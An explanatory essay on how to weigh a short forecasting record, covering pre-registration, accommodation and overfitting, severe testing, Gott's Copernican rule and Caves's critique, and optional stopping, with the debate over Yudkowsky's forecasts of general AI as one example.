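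The ratio still depends on the spread chosen for the rival. If the rival is that coverage lies somewhere between 50% and 80%, with all values equally likely, the ratio is 2.4 in favour of the claim. If the range is 80% to 100%, the ratio is 0.53, which favours the rival. Kass and Raftery list this sensitivity to priors among the chief limitations of Bayes factors and recommend repeating the calculation with several priors. They also warn against giving the rival a very wide spread in the hope of being neutral. Much of the rival's probability then goes to values that fit the results badly, which favours the precise hypothesis.

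All these calculations assume that the friend fixed the intervals before knowing the outcomes. Someone who chooses them afterwards can always report five hits, whether the rule is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is then 1, no matter how many hits they report.

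## The third view: count only predictions fixed in advance

One way to guard against predictions chosen after the event is to count only those the forecaster can show were fixed beforehand. Scientists follow this principle when they register a hypothesis before collecting data. So does Metaculus, a website where members enter probabilities for future events and are scored when the questions resolve.

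### Four conditions for a track record

In a May 2022 LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 applied this standard to predictions about AI and set four conditions for a track record. The forecaster must register the forecasts in advance and word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened. The forecasts must include probabilities, so that others can check calibration, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999 did not say how many would be enough.

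The post compares people who don't meet these conditions to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can say when, and takes credit each time the market falls.

Jotto999's main target was Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In April and May 2022, the date Metaculus forecast for an early form of general AI twice moved about five years earlier. The second move followed the release of Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for needing such news to reach a conclusion they could have reached earlier, but he had not entered his own forecast. Jotto999 thought anyone claiming to be more accurate than scored forecasters should submit forecasts for scoring too.

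Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years partly because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 answered that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them, and that a very uncertain forecaster can give a wide interval. Forecasts about the next thirty years take thirty years to resolve, so Jotto999 recommended starting with three-year questions. People calibrated over three years may still do badly over thirty, but Jotto999 expected them to do better than people who had failed the shorter test. That is plausible, though the post has no data on it.

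### What informal claims are worth

Several commenters thought this standard excluded useful evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo considered his own forecasts of general AI better than the typical Metaculus forecast. He admitted that he had little record to prove it, since most of the relevant questions had not resolved, and he still thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus.

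Zack Davis gave an example of an informal prediction that was clear enough to judge. The economist Robin Hanson had said that AI would be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models then learned from ordinary writing. But Davis agreed that judging in retrospect whose worldview looks "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record.

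Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on some parts of their 2008 debate about AI and worse on others that mattered as much. He wanted people to make predictions that could settle such arguments. He and Yudkowsky had looked for some but agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of them put the probability at 16% and the other at 8%. If an AI won gold, the result would favour the higher forecast by 2 to 1, but if none did, it would favour the lower one by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano expected the result to be "mostly noise".

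Yudkowsky had said that his median date for general AI was well before 2050, and the Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, counted this as weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour and said that nearly all his own knowledge came from updates of this size. Elsewhere he estimated that a hundred scored forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply only 1–10% of the evidence for judging someone's reasoning about general AI. He also accused Jotto999 of a double standard for sharing a post that used equally informal evidence to argue that Yudkowsky's track record was bad.

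Yudkowsky claimed one success. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which he said implicitly predicted another move, and the forecast moved a month later. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast was so volatile that it had about an 80% chance of shortening by five years within three years anyway. The same commenter also gave it an 85% chance of lengthening by five years, and both soon happened. The forecast date went from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022, and later came back to March 2038.

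Even if Yudkowsky had been certain that the shortening would happen, the outcome would favour him over artifex's 80% by only 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1. Bensinger is right that an informal claim can be evidence, but unless the claim was registered in advance with a stated probability, listeners have to guess how probable the claimant thought the event was and what would have counted as a miss. They usually make these guesses after the claimant has explained what the claim meant.

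However, insisting on clear questions can leave out important predictions. Donald Hobson gave the example of someone in 1970 who says that future progress will be in computers more than in rockets. This was right, but any single test of it could fail to capture what the person meant. Jotto999 suggested using several questions, such as how many people would own computers and how many would have flown in a rocket. David Manheim, reviewing the post later, agreed that confidence in predictions rarely rests on calibration data. He thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in that community had a substantial record.

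### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call it *accommodation* when someone fits a theory to facts already known. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, compare three scientists whose theories fit the same result. The first predicted it, the second accommodated it, and the third accommodated it but pretends to have predicted it. The third seems to be cheating, and a natural explanation is that prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does, so she is claiming support she does not have.

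The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis, whereas a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen.

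Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) defends prediction with an example about an apparently normal coin. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results, and adds a prediction that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, also ending with heads, and the first 99 come out as written. Although both lists match the first 99 tosses, the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on toss 100 at about 50% in the first case and close to 100% in the second.

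Bayes' rule explains the difference. Suppose a listener gives odds of one in a trillion that a given person can foresee coin tosses. Someone who is guessing gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)^99, while someone with a perfect method is certain to get them right. The 99 successes multiply the odds by 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, so the listener should now be almost certain that the second person has a method, and should trust it on toss 100. The first person could have copied down 99 results with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at one in a trillion.

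The example needs a long run of successes to work. Five correct tosses multiply the odds by only 32, and this listener would need about forty correct tosses to reach even odds.

Maher thought that chemists had reasoned in the same way about Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleyev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight and predicted the properties of three undiscovered ones. Most scientists were sceptical until other chemists found two of the predicted elements, gallium and scandium. Confidence in the third prediction then rose sharply, and in 1882 the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal without waiting for the last element, which was found in 1886. Two more elements added little data to the original 62, so Maher concluded that the successful predictions had persuaded chemists that looking for patterns among the elements was a reliable method. Historians still dispute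 how much it mattered that the predictions came before the discoveries.

### Choosing a rule to fit the results

Accommodation also risks *overfitting*, which means matching the accidents in past data along with any lasting pattern. Suppose the friend finds that doubling the builder's quote would have predicted three of five past bills. Adding "but triple it for houses built before 1930" makes the rule fit all five. However, the other two jobs may just have gone badly for reasons unrelated to the age of the houses.

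Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against this risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything before proposing hers. If nobody else knows what the theories are or how the two women built them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. If the theories are available, others can compare them directly, using a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

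score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

With natural logarithms, each extra adjustable parameter lowers a rule's score by one point. A rule with two more parameters must therefore make the data at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable to score as well. The formula is only a rough guide for five results, because it relies on a large-sample approximation. If Penny and Annie turn out to have proposed the same theory, it doesn't matter who predicted what.

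Someone can also overfit by searching through many simple rules. Machine Learning Times describes how David Leinweber, who wrote *Nerds on Wall Street*, fitted a deliberately silly formula to eleven annual values of a stock index. Those values give ten yearly rises or falls. If unrelated statistics each have an even chance of moving the same way as the index in a given year, about one in a thousand will match all ten moves by luck.

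Under the *severity requirement*, a general principle from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if it had any (Mayo 2024). That probability is the test's *severity*. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (Mayo 2022) explains that severity always concerns a particular claim, so one set of results can test some claims severely and others hardly at all.

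Suppose the friend fixed one rule in advance and all five predictions were hits. A rule with only 50% coverage would miss at least once in five predictions 97% of the time, so the claim that coverage is above 50% has passed with a severity of 97%. The severity is 83% for the claim that coverage is above 70%, and 67% for the claim that it is above 80%.

Suppose the friend tried twenty rules on the same five cases and reported the best one. If every rule had 50% coverage and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would have a perfect record would be 47%. The severity for the claim that coverage is above 50% therefore falls from 97% to 53%.

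Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, argues that Bayes factors don't account for this. The likelihood ratio of 10.5 in favour of 80% coverage over 50% depends only on the chosen rule's five hits, so it is the same whether the friend tried one rule or twenty. One reply, from Maher, is that a Bayesian can treat how someone arrived at a hypothesis as part of the evidence. The listener should then ask how likely the friend was to find *some* perfect rule. That probability is almost 100% if all twenty rules have 80% coverage and 47% if they all have 50%, so the ratio falls to about 2.1. Both approaches sharply discount the result, provided the friend admits to trying the other nineteen rules.

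### When the date of a prediction matters

Maher argues that a successful prediction is evidence of a method's reliability only when people don't already know how reliable the method is. If observers knew that the person who copied down 99 tosses controlled the coin with a magnet, they would trust that person's prediction for toss 100 too. If they knew that the person who predicted all 99 was guessing, they would attribute the success to luck and give the prediction for toss 100 even odds.

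The date of a prediction also matters less when everyone can see the pattern. In a variation by the philosopher Marc Lange, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Someone who predicted those tosses and someone who only watched them both expect the pattern to continue, and they seem about equally credible.

Past cases can therefore count in favour of a fixed formula. Suppose the friend's whole rule is "the final bill will be between 1.5 and 2.5 times the first quote", and a neighbour has a drawer of old quotes and bills that the friend has never seen. Anyone can apply the rule to them and count the hits. Those bills could not have influenced the choice of rule, so they test it as well as similar future bills would. Philosophers call such evidence *use-novel*. Their standard example is the oddities in Mercury's orbit, which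 astronomers already knew about. On this account, Einstein did not use them to construct his theory of relativity.

Nate Silver, quoted in Caldwell's *Thoughts on the Human Aspect of Overfitting*, said that a model deserves "zero credit/blame for predictive accuracy" until it has made predictions disclosed ahead of time. This is a sensible precaution with election models, because their builders already know who won past elections, but it goes too far as a general principle. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of all the tickets in the urn are black. The data strongly support this conclusion even though it was drawn from them. Mayo makes a similar point with a class's average test score, which is calculated from the scores but could hardly fit them if it were wrong.

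Most personal rules are much more flexible than a formula. The friend who always doubles the builder's quote can still decide whether the rule applies to small repairs or whether the quote includes tax. A habit of judgement is even harder to specify, because the person using it may not know what it is. The philosopher Roger White argues that even well-informed scientists can't fully know how reliable their own reasoning is, so successful predictions can teach them something about it. People who rely on hunches can learn about their own reliability in the same way.

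The friend should therefore write down the rule, the cases it covers, and the next interval with its stated level, and give a dated copy to someone else. This prevents later adjustments, but it also gives the friend a stake in the outcome. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to have been manipulated to fit the hypothesis. The same applies to a neighbour's old bills if the neighbour hands over all of them.

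## The fourth view: judge the reasoning behind the rule, with Gott's rule as the test case

Suppose the friend always doubles a builder's quote, and this has worked five times out of five. The friend explains that builders quote low to win the job and then charge for extras. If the sixth job has a fixed-price contract, that reason no longer applies, so the five hits are a poor guide to the sixth bill, and you couldn't tell this from the hits alone.

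People who take the fourth view think that when results are few, checking whether the rule's assumptions hold in the new case is more informative than the rule's record. The physicist Carlton Caves wrote in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that scientists should work out what their methods assume, "so that you know when to abandon what you are doing". He was criticising a rule for predicting how long things last, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993. Gott's rule makes a good test case because its derivation takes a few lines, its reported record had no misses, and a critic offered to bet money against it.

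### Deriving the rule from a random moment

Gott's rule uses only a thing's age. It assumes that nothing is special about the moment when someone observes the thing, so that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and its end. Gott calls this assumption the *Copernican principle*, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

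Divide the thing's total duration into the past and the future, as seen from the moment of observation. The future is at least Y times as long as the past only if the past makes up no more than 1/(1 + Y) of the total. Since the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance of that is also 1/(1 + Y):

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

With Y = 1, the thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. There is a 75% chance that its future is at least a third as long as its past, and a 25% chance that it is at least three times as long. The 50% interval for its future therefore runs from 1/3 of its present age to 3 times that age. The 95% interval leaves out the first and last fortieths of the lifetime, so it runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. An 80% interval, the kind the friend gives, would run from 1/9 of the present age to 9 times that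 age.

### Gott's own evidence

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) wrote that he thought of the rule on holiday in 1969, while standing at the Berlin Wall. The Wall was eight years old, and he told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

After the *Nature* article, three mathematicians at the University of Southampton applied the 95% version to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They predicted that it would last at least another 4.3 months and less than another 546 years. It lost power about three and a half years later.

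Gott's largest test used the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were running in New York on 27 May 1993, the day his article appeared. By November 1997, 36 had closed, all inside their 95% intervals. He cited *The Will Rogers Follies*, which had been open for 757 days and closed after another 101, and *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, which had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, within its upper limit of 936 more days.

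The Berlin Wall prediction is weak evidence for Gott's rule. Gott gave it a 50% chance of being right, so even a rival who had been certain of the outcome would gain only a 2 to 1 advantage over him. People also hear about the prediction because it came true. His predictions about the shows are better evidence because he fixed the list and the intervals in advance.

### What 36 hits are worth

If the 95% intervals were calibrated and the shows independent, the chance of 36 hits out of 36 would be 0.95^36, or about 16%, so a perfect record would not be surprising. A rule with 80% coverage would get 36 hits only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the record is strong evidence against coverage that low. The exact lower bound on coverage, calculated as for the friend's five hits, is 92%.

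But the intervals are very wide. The upper end of each is 39 × 39 = 1,521 times the lower end. For a show that has been open for 100 days, the interval starts less than three days from now and ends more than ten years from now. A theatregoer could ignore the shows' ages and predict that each would close between one week and 29 years later. The ratio between the ends of that interval is about the same, and the prediction would have been right for both of Gott's examples.

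The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave a 95% interval of 3.15 to about 4,800 years for its future. In a 2000 article, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves complained that anyone could have written down an interval that wide without any analysis. Caves thought people should look instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long futures. It gave *Nature* a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years and a 10% chance of at least another 1,107.

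Gott's 50% intervals would also have been a harder test of his rule on the shows. Both of his examples would have missed, since *The Will Rogers Follies* closed before its interval began at 252 days and *Kiss of the Spider Woman* ran far past the end of its interval at 72 days. A calibrated 50% rule misses twice in a row a quarter of the time, and Gott may have picked these two shows because they were extreme, so the two misses prove nothing by themselves. The number of misses among all 36 shows would have been informative, but his article doesn't report it.

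The eight shows still open in 1997 were unresolved, but they had all outlasted their lower limits and could miss only by running too long. A show that was more than about six weeks old in May 1993 could not have done that by 1997, because 39 times its age had not yet passed. Its only possible miss by then was an early closing, which has a 2.5% chance under the rule. If all 44 shows were that old, a calibrated rule would still have had no misses 33% of the time, so the test was probably easier to pass than the 16% suggests.

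A news article quoted in the MetaFilter forum thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017) gives a later count. By 2016, 42 of the shows had closed inside their intervals and two were still running. Gott said he could be wrong about both and still have at least 95% right.

### What the rule assumes once the age is known

Caves accepts Gott's argument when the observer doesn't know how old something is. Unsurprisingly, about half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives. But Gott's predictions start from a known age. For a 60-year-old in the crowd, the rule gives a 50% chance of living to 120, and for a one-month-old baby, it gives a 2.5% chance of dying before the next day's game.

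Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. Let S(t) be the chance, judged beforehand, that such a thing lasts at least as long as t. For a thing whose age is now p, the correct formula is

P(future ≥ Y × p) = S((1 + Y) × p) / S(p)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that doubling the age halves the number of survivors, whether the age goes from one week to two or from one century to two. Caves says such a thing has no identifiable time scale. Anyone who uses the rule must therefore believe that nothing about the thing, such as a natural lifespan or a repair schedule, makes any particular age more dangerous than the general pattern implies.

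Many things don't fit this pattern. People wear out, so a 50-year-old doesn't have the one in three chance of reaching 150 that the rule implies. An excited atom's chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has been excited. A 30-minute kitchen timer that has run for 20 minutes has exactly ten left, but the rule gives it a 50% chance of running for at least another 20.

Gott also endorsed a Bayesian derivation, which a critic named Buch had suggested in *Nature*. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/T for the total duration T, assumes that the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere within T, and arrives at the same formula. Caves found an error in this derivation too. It leaves out the fact that someone who looks at a random moment is more likely to find a long-lasting thing in progress than a short-lived one, since something that lasts ten years can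 be seen on ten times as many days as something that lasts one. When he included this, the prior that leads to Gott's rule became 1/T². He stressed that he had shown only the two derivations to be wrong, not the rule itself, and that anyone who can't identify a time scale should still use the rule.

A related idea, *Lindy's law*, holds that the expected remaining life of a technology or other non-perishable thing is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the idea to detectable signals from other civilisations, shows that this requires lifetimes to follow a power law in which the probability density falls faster than 1/T², where T is the lifetime. Under Gott's rule, the density falls exactly as 1/T², so the average remaining lifetime it predicts is infinite.

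The assumption that older things last longer has to be checked case by case. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tested it for several kinds of facts stored in databases. In nearly all of them, facts that had survived longer were less likely to need replacing. The exception was chemotherapy treatments, which run on a fixed schedule and so are more likely to end as they get older.

New York shows are closer to Gott's assumption than people or timers are, because their runs vary so much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bright Lights, Broken Dreams* describes a study of 91 Broadway shows that opened over three seasons in the late 1990s. More than half closed after ten performances or fewer, while six ran for more than 800. Gott's rule still fits these figures badly. Under the rule, a show that has just passed its tenth performance has about a 1 in 80 chance of reaching 800. At most 45 shows got past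 ten, so the expected number of runs that long is less than one. Gott could object that the tenth performance isn't a random moment in a show's life, but then investors couldn't use the rule to decide whether to back a show at that point.

Caves also named some time scales for shows, such as the wait for the first reviews, how long a producer will put up with losses, and the decade or more over which tastes change. For *Nature*, he replaced Gott's assumption with a constant risk of closing, set so that a journal lasts 60 years on average. The chance of another 123 years fell from 50% to 13%. With a risk that declined with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule requires, the chance was 31%. He claimed only that the answer depends heavily on an unstated assumption in Gott's rule, not that either figure was right.

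### Why the New York test was nearly certain to succeed

Gott's 44 shows were all the shows listed on a single day, whatever their ages, and his argument is valid for that kind of sample no matter how long shows usually last. If 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for New York theatre, about 95% of the shows running that day should have been in the middle 95% of their runs, and the intervals for those shows were bound to be right. The 36 correct predictions therefore tested whether the day was ordinary, not whether a theatregoer who knows that a particular show has been open for two years should give it even odds of lasting two more.

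A commenter called Bloix made the same point about the Berlin Wall in reply to a blog post about Gott. If someone had applied the 95% rule every month from the Wall's construction in August 1961 until it fell in November 1989, the prediction would have been right in about 95% of those months. The same would have been true if the Wall had lasted five years or five hundred. The prediction would have been wrong in the last months, when a warning would have been most useful.

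Gott's 50% interval for the Wall would have been right if he had visited at any time between the autumn of 1968 and the autumn of 1982. He went in the summer of 1969. If he had gone a year earlier, the prediction would have narrowly missed.

### The bet on six old dogs

Caves wanted a test that the rule could fail. In late 1999 he e-mailed his physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about pet dogs, and compiled a list of 24 with their names, breeds and dates of birth. He had the list notarised and put it in his personnel file. Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these six that it would not live to twice its age.

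Under Gott's rule, each of the six dogs had a 50% chance of doubling its age. Caves offered Gott 2-to-1 odds, so Gott would have won $2,000 for each dog that did and lost $1,000 for each that didn't. By his own rule, his expected gain was $500 a dog, or $3,000 in all. He would have lost money overall only if five or six of the dogs failed to double their age, and under the rule the probability of that was 7/64, or about 11%. The probability that all six would fail was 1/64.

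Gott turned down the bet. Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008 and found that all six dogs had died. None could have doubled its age before December 2009, so all six results went against the rule, and Caves would have won $6,000.

Most people would have expected this, because few dogs live to 20. Suppose the rival forecast gives each dog a 95% chance of dying before it doubles its age. If the deaths were independent, the rival gave a probability of about 74% to all six dogs dying before doubling their age, which is 47 times the probability under Gott's rule. The 36 shows are weaker evidence. They give a likelihood ratio of 1 against a rival whose intervals also have 95% coverage, and favour Gott's rule by about 7 to 1 if the rival's coverage is only 90%.

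The question mattered as much as the choice of dogs. For a dog aged 12, Gott's 95% interval would have run from nearly four months to 468 years, so the prediction would have counted as a hit unless the dog died before the interval began. Gott could therefore have had a good record on this question and a terrible one on the other with the same old dogs.

Gott replied that the bet was biased and that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the 24, according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He expected his 95% intervals to be right for about 95% of the whole list. Caves agreed that the rule suits a sample chosen without regard to age, but pointed out that Gott kept applying it to single things whose ages he knew. Caves later reported outcomes for only the six old dogs, so Gott's prediction for all 24 has not been scored.

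Gott is probably right about the 24 dogs, but this does little to support his rule. The rule underestimates how long puppies have left to live and overestimates how long old dogs have left, and across a mixed group the two errors can cancel out. It can therefore have the right coverage over the whole list but fail the stricter standard of auto-calibration, because it gives the wrong odds for almost every dog. Correct coverage over the list is little help to an owner who wants to know how long a particular 12-year-old dog will live.

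Gott can also fairly say that he had already set limits on the rule. In his 1997 article, he advised against using it at a wedding, since the guests are there to see the marriage begin, and said that statistics on human lifespans predict a person's death better than the rule does. By that standard, people shouldn't use it for dogs either. But Caves noted that Gott had applied the rule to himself at age 46 and got a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1,806 more years. The dogs are strong evidence against using the rule on anything of known age, but no evidence against using it where nobody knows the relevant time scale.

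### Critics choose their examples too

Caves picked the old dogs because he expected to win. Other critics also chose cases they expected to win, including some things that were still new. In July 2007 the philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Against the Copernicans*, offered to bet that the World Wide Web, then about 15 years old, would survive until around 2025. Gott's rule gave this a chance of no more than 50%. He also offered to bet that the iPhone, which had been on sale for three weeks, would last another three. He would have won both bets, but each result could favour his forecast over Gott's rule by no more than about 2 to 1.

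One commenter objected that there was something special about the moment in every case Weatherson mocked. This is reasonable for the iPhone, because three weeks after a launch, like a wedding, is near the beginning. Weatherson answered that if such knowledge makes a moment special, people know something special about almost everything, so the rule is useless. Letting people call a moment special after they lose a bet would also allow them to excuse any loss.

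Baseball provides two cases that somebody chose for other reasons. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, recalled asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series. Glanz was a *New York Times* journalist and a fan of the team, which had last won in 1917. Gott gave a 95% chance that it would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077. The White Sox won in 2005, within that interval. Caves calculated that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a title by then. Giving every major-league club an equal chance each year would have put the probability at 26%.

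Caves also discussed the Chicago Cubs in 2008, when they had gone 99 years without a title. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without one. If all 30 clubs had an equal chance each year, the probability would be 3.5%. Caves thought that even a bad team would improve sooner than the rule suggested, because players and owners change. The Cubs won in 2016. The probability of a title by then was about 8% under Gott's rule and 26% under equal chances.

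Judged on the exact years the two teams won, equal chances did better than Gott's rule by about 2.5 to 1 for the White Sox and 3 to 1 for the Cubs, or roughly 7 to 1 combined. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the dogs, and two famous losing teams are not a fair sample of 30 clubs. A club that never ended its drought would have counted in Gott's favour. A fairer test would have applied both forecasts to every club in 1996 and scored all the results.

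### Testing a rule where its rivals disagree

Six results on which two forecasts disagree can outweigh 36 on which they agree, so a tester should first look for cases where the rule and a sensible rival disagree. For Gott's rule, these are very young and very old things with known lifespans. Shows in the middle of their runs, judged by intervals that stretch from days to decades, are close to the worst test cases.

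The friend who doubles builders' quotes can do the same. Suppose a neighbour thinks bills are usually about 10% above the quote. On a £10,000 job, the friend's 80% interval might be £17,000 to £23,000 and the neighbour's £10,000 to £12,000. A listener could then learn a good deal from one bill.

A critic can abuse such a test by searching for the few cases in which a good rule fails. To guard against this, the two sides could first agree on the kinds of job that the rule covers, then list the upcoming jobs on which their forecasts differ, and draw some at random. Caves did part of this by fixing his list of dogs before any of them died, but he alone decided which ones to bet on.

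### When the reasoning misleads

Judging the reasoning works only if the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. *Nature* published Gott's argument, and the Bayesian repair looked more rigorous but, by Caves's account, contained an error of its own. Arguments against the rule can be just as hard to judge. Weatherson imagined two plays, A and B, with A the older. Suppose A has been open for 100 weeks and B for ten. The rule gives B a 50% chance of lasting another ten weeks. Both plays have been open together for ten weeks, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both will still be open in another ten. These two figures imply that if B is still open then, A is certain to be open too, which is absurd.

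His commenters disagreed about what had gone wrong. One said that the moment of observation wasn't random for play A, because nobody could have seen both plays before B opened. Another replied that this would rule out nearly every use of the formula, since something else has always started more recently. The explanation that best fits Caves's analysis is a third one, that the formula needs a particular pattern of lifetimes, and when two independent plays each follow that pattern, the time they are both open doesn't follow it. Weatherson's argument refutes the universal version of the rule without using any resolved predictions, but it doesn't rule out a restricted version.

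The most famous use of Gott's rule is still in dispute after more than thirty years, and no result will settle it soon. Gott took the human species to be 200,000 years old and gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. Caves rejected this, arguing that human survival depends on what people do and that the Copernican principle has no bearing on it. But *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds that Gott's method leads to effectively the same conclusions as most Bayesian versions of the *Doomsday argument*, which estimates how many humans will ever live from how many have been born so far.

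A rule can also work before anyone knows why. When chemists found the elements Mendeleyev had predicted, nobody could explain why the properties of elements repeat. Physicists explained the pattern in the twentieth century, from the structure of atoms. A chemist in 1880 who refused to trust the periodic table until someone explained it would have ignored a good forecasting rule.

The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, since people can usually think of a reason for a rule that has just worked. The friend may have had five hits before coming up with the story about builders quoting low. We can still test the story, because it implies that bills on fixed-price jobs should be close to the quote, while a rule of doubling every quote implies that they should be about twice the quote.

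## Whether it matters when the count stops and whose record is noticed

The friend reported the record after the fifth prediction, when all five had come true. If the fifth had missed, the friend might have waited for a few more results or said nothing. Statisticians use the term *optional stopping* for looking at the results so far and then deciding whether to collect more. People who take the first view think this can ruin a test, while many Bayesians think it makes no difference.

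### Checking after every result

Suppose each of the friend's intervals has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. After each prediction, the friend runs a binomial test against that 50% rate, and announces success as soon as the chance of a record at least that good is below 5%. This can first happen after five predictions, since five straight hits have a 3.1% chance. After that, seven hits out of eight, nine out of eleven, or ten out of thirteen would also be enough. Over twenty predictions, the chance of announcing success at some point is about 10%, twice the test's 5% threshold. If the friend can also choose where the count starts, five hits in a row anywhere among the twenty are enough, which has a 25% chance of happening.

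Longer records don't solve the problem of choosing when to stop. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two forecasters who gave probabilities for 600 yes-or-no events. In one version, the true chance of each event was halfway between the two forecasts, so neither forecaster was better. An ordinary test at the 5% threshold should then wrongly favour the second forecaster 5% of the time. When the tester also looked after 150, 300 and 450 events, and stopped at the first significant difference, this happened 12% of the time. Optional stopping raised the rate to as much as 15% in their simulations, and the increase depended on the number of looks rather than the number of events.

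Sanborn and Hills (2014), in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, report that the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at the 5% threshold is 14% with five looks at the data, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. Someone who never stops looking is certain to reject it eventually.

The traditional advice is to fix the number of results in advance and wait. That has a drawback too. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. Halfway through, she notices that its forecasts are badly biased. She can't run the ordinary test now, because she chose the moment after seeing the data. But if she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the full year's results may look fine.

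### Why many Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote with Savage in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". Rouder (2014) defends their position in *Optional stopping*.

Among 1,000 forecasters with 80% coverage and 1,000 with 50%, about 328 of the first group and 31 of the second will have perfect records after five predictions. If everyone with a perfect record stops and announces it while the others carry on, a listener who hears one of these announcements should give odds of 10.5 to 1 that it came from the first group. Those odds don't depend on what the others do next or on whether the announcers had always planned to stop at five. The decision to stop depended only on the results, which the listener has already taken into account.

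Rouder checked this by simulating 20,000 sets of data with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of a given size, starting from even odds. In one run, he collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or he had 25 observations. Among sets that ended with roughly the same odds, the proportions with and without an effect matched those odds. In a related simulation, he stopped as soon as an ordinary 5% test gave a significant result, again with at most 25 observations. That test gave a false positive 11.5% of the time, but the Bayesian odds were still accurate.

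Sanborn and Hills objected that a researcher can greatly improve the chance of getting evidence in the desired direction by choosing when to stop collecting data. Rouder accepted that stopping rules change how often each value of the odds turns up. But he replied that they don't change what a given value means, which is all that a listener who has just heard "10.5 to 1" needs to know.

This works as long as the two hypotheses describe the forecasters who actually exist. Rouder drew the true effects from the same distribution he used as the prior in his version with many possible effect sizes. A real listener can't be sure that the prior matches the true distribution. Suppose a listener compares 50% coverage with a rival hypothesis under which every coverage from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the friend stops as soon as the listener's ratio against 50% passes 10. The earliest that can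 happen is after seven straight hits, when the ratio is 16. But if the better forecasters actually have 60% coverage, seven straight hits are only 1.2^7, or about 3.6, times as probable for them as for someone with 50%.

The listener can also be not impressed enough. After 12 hits out of 20, the listener's ratio is about 0.4, whereas comparing 60% with 50% gives 1.5. Both kinds of error occur when the number of predictions is fixed, but a friend who stops on a good run picks out the moments when the listener is too impressed.

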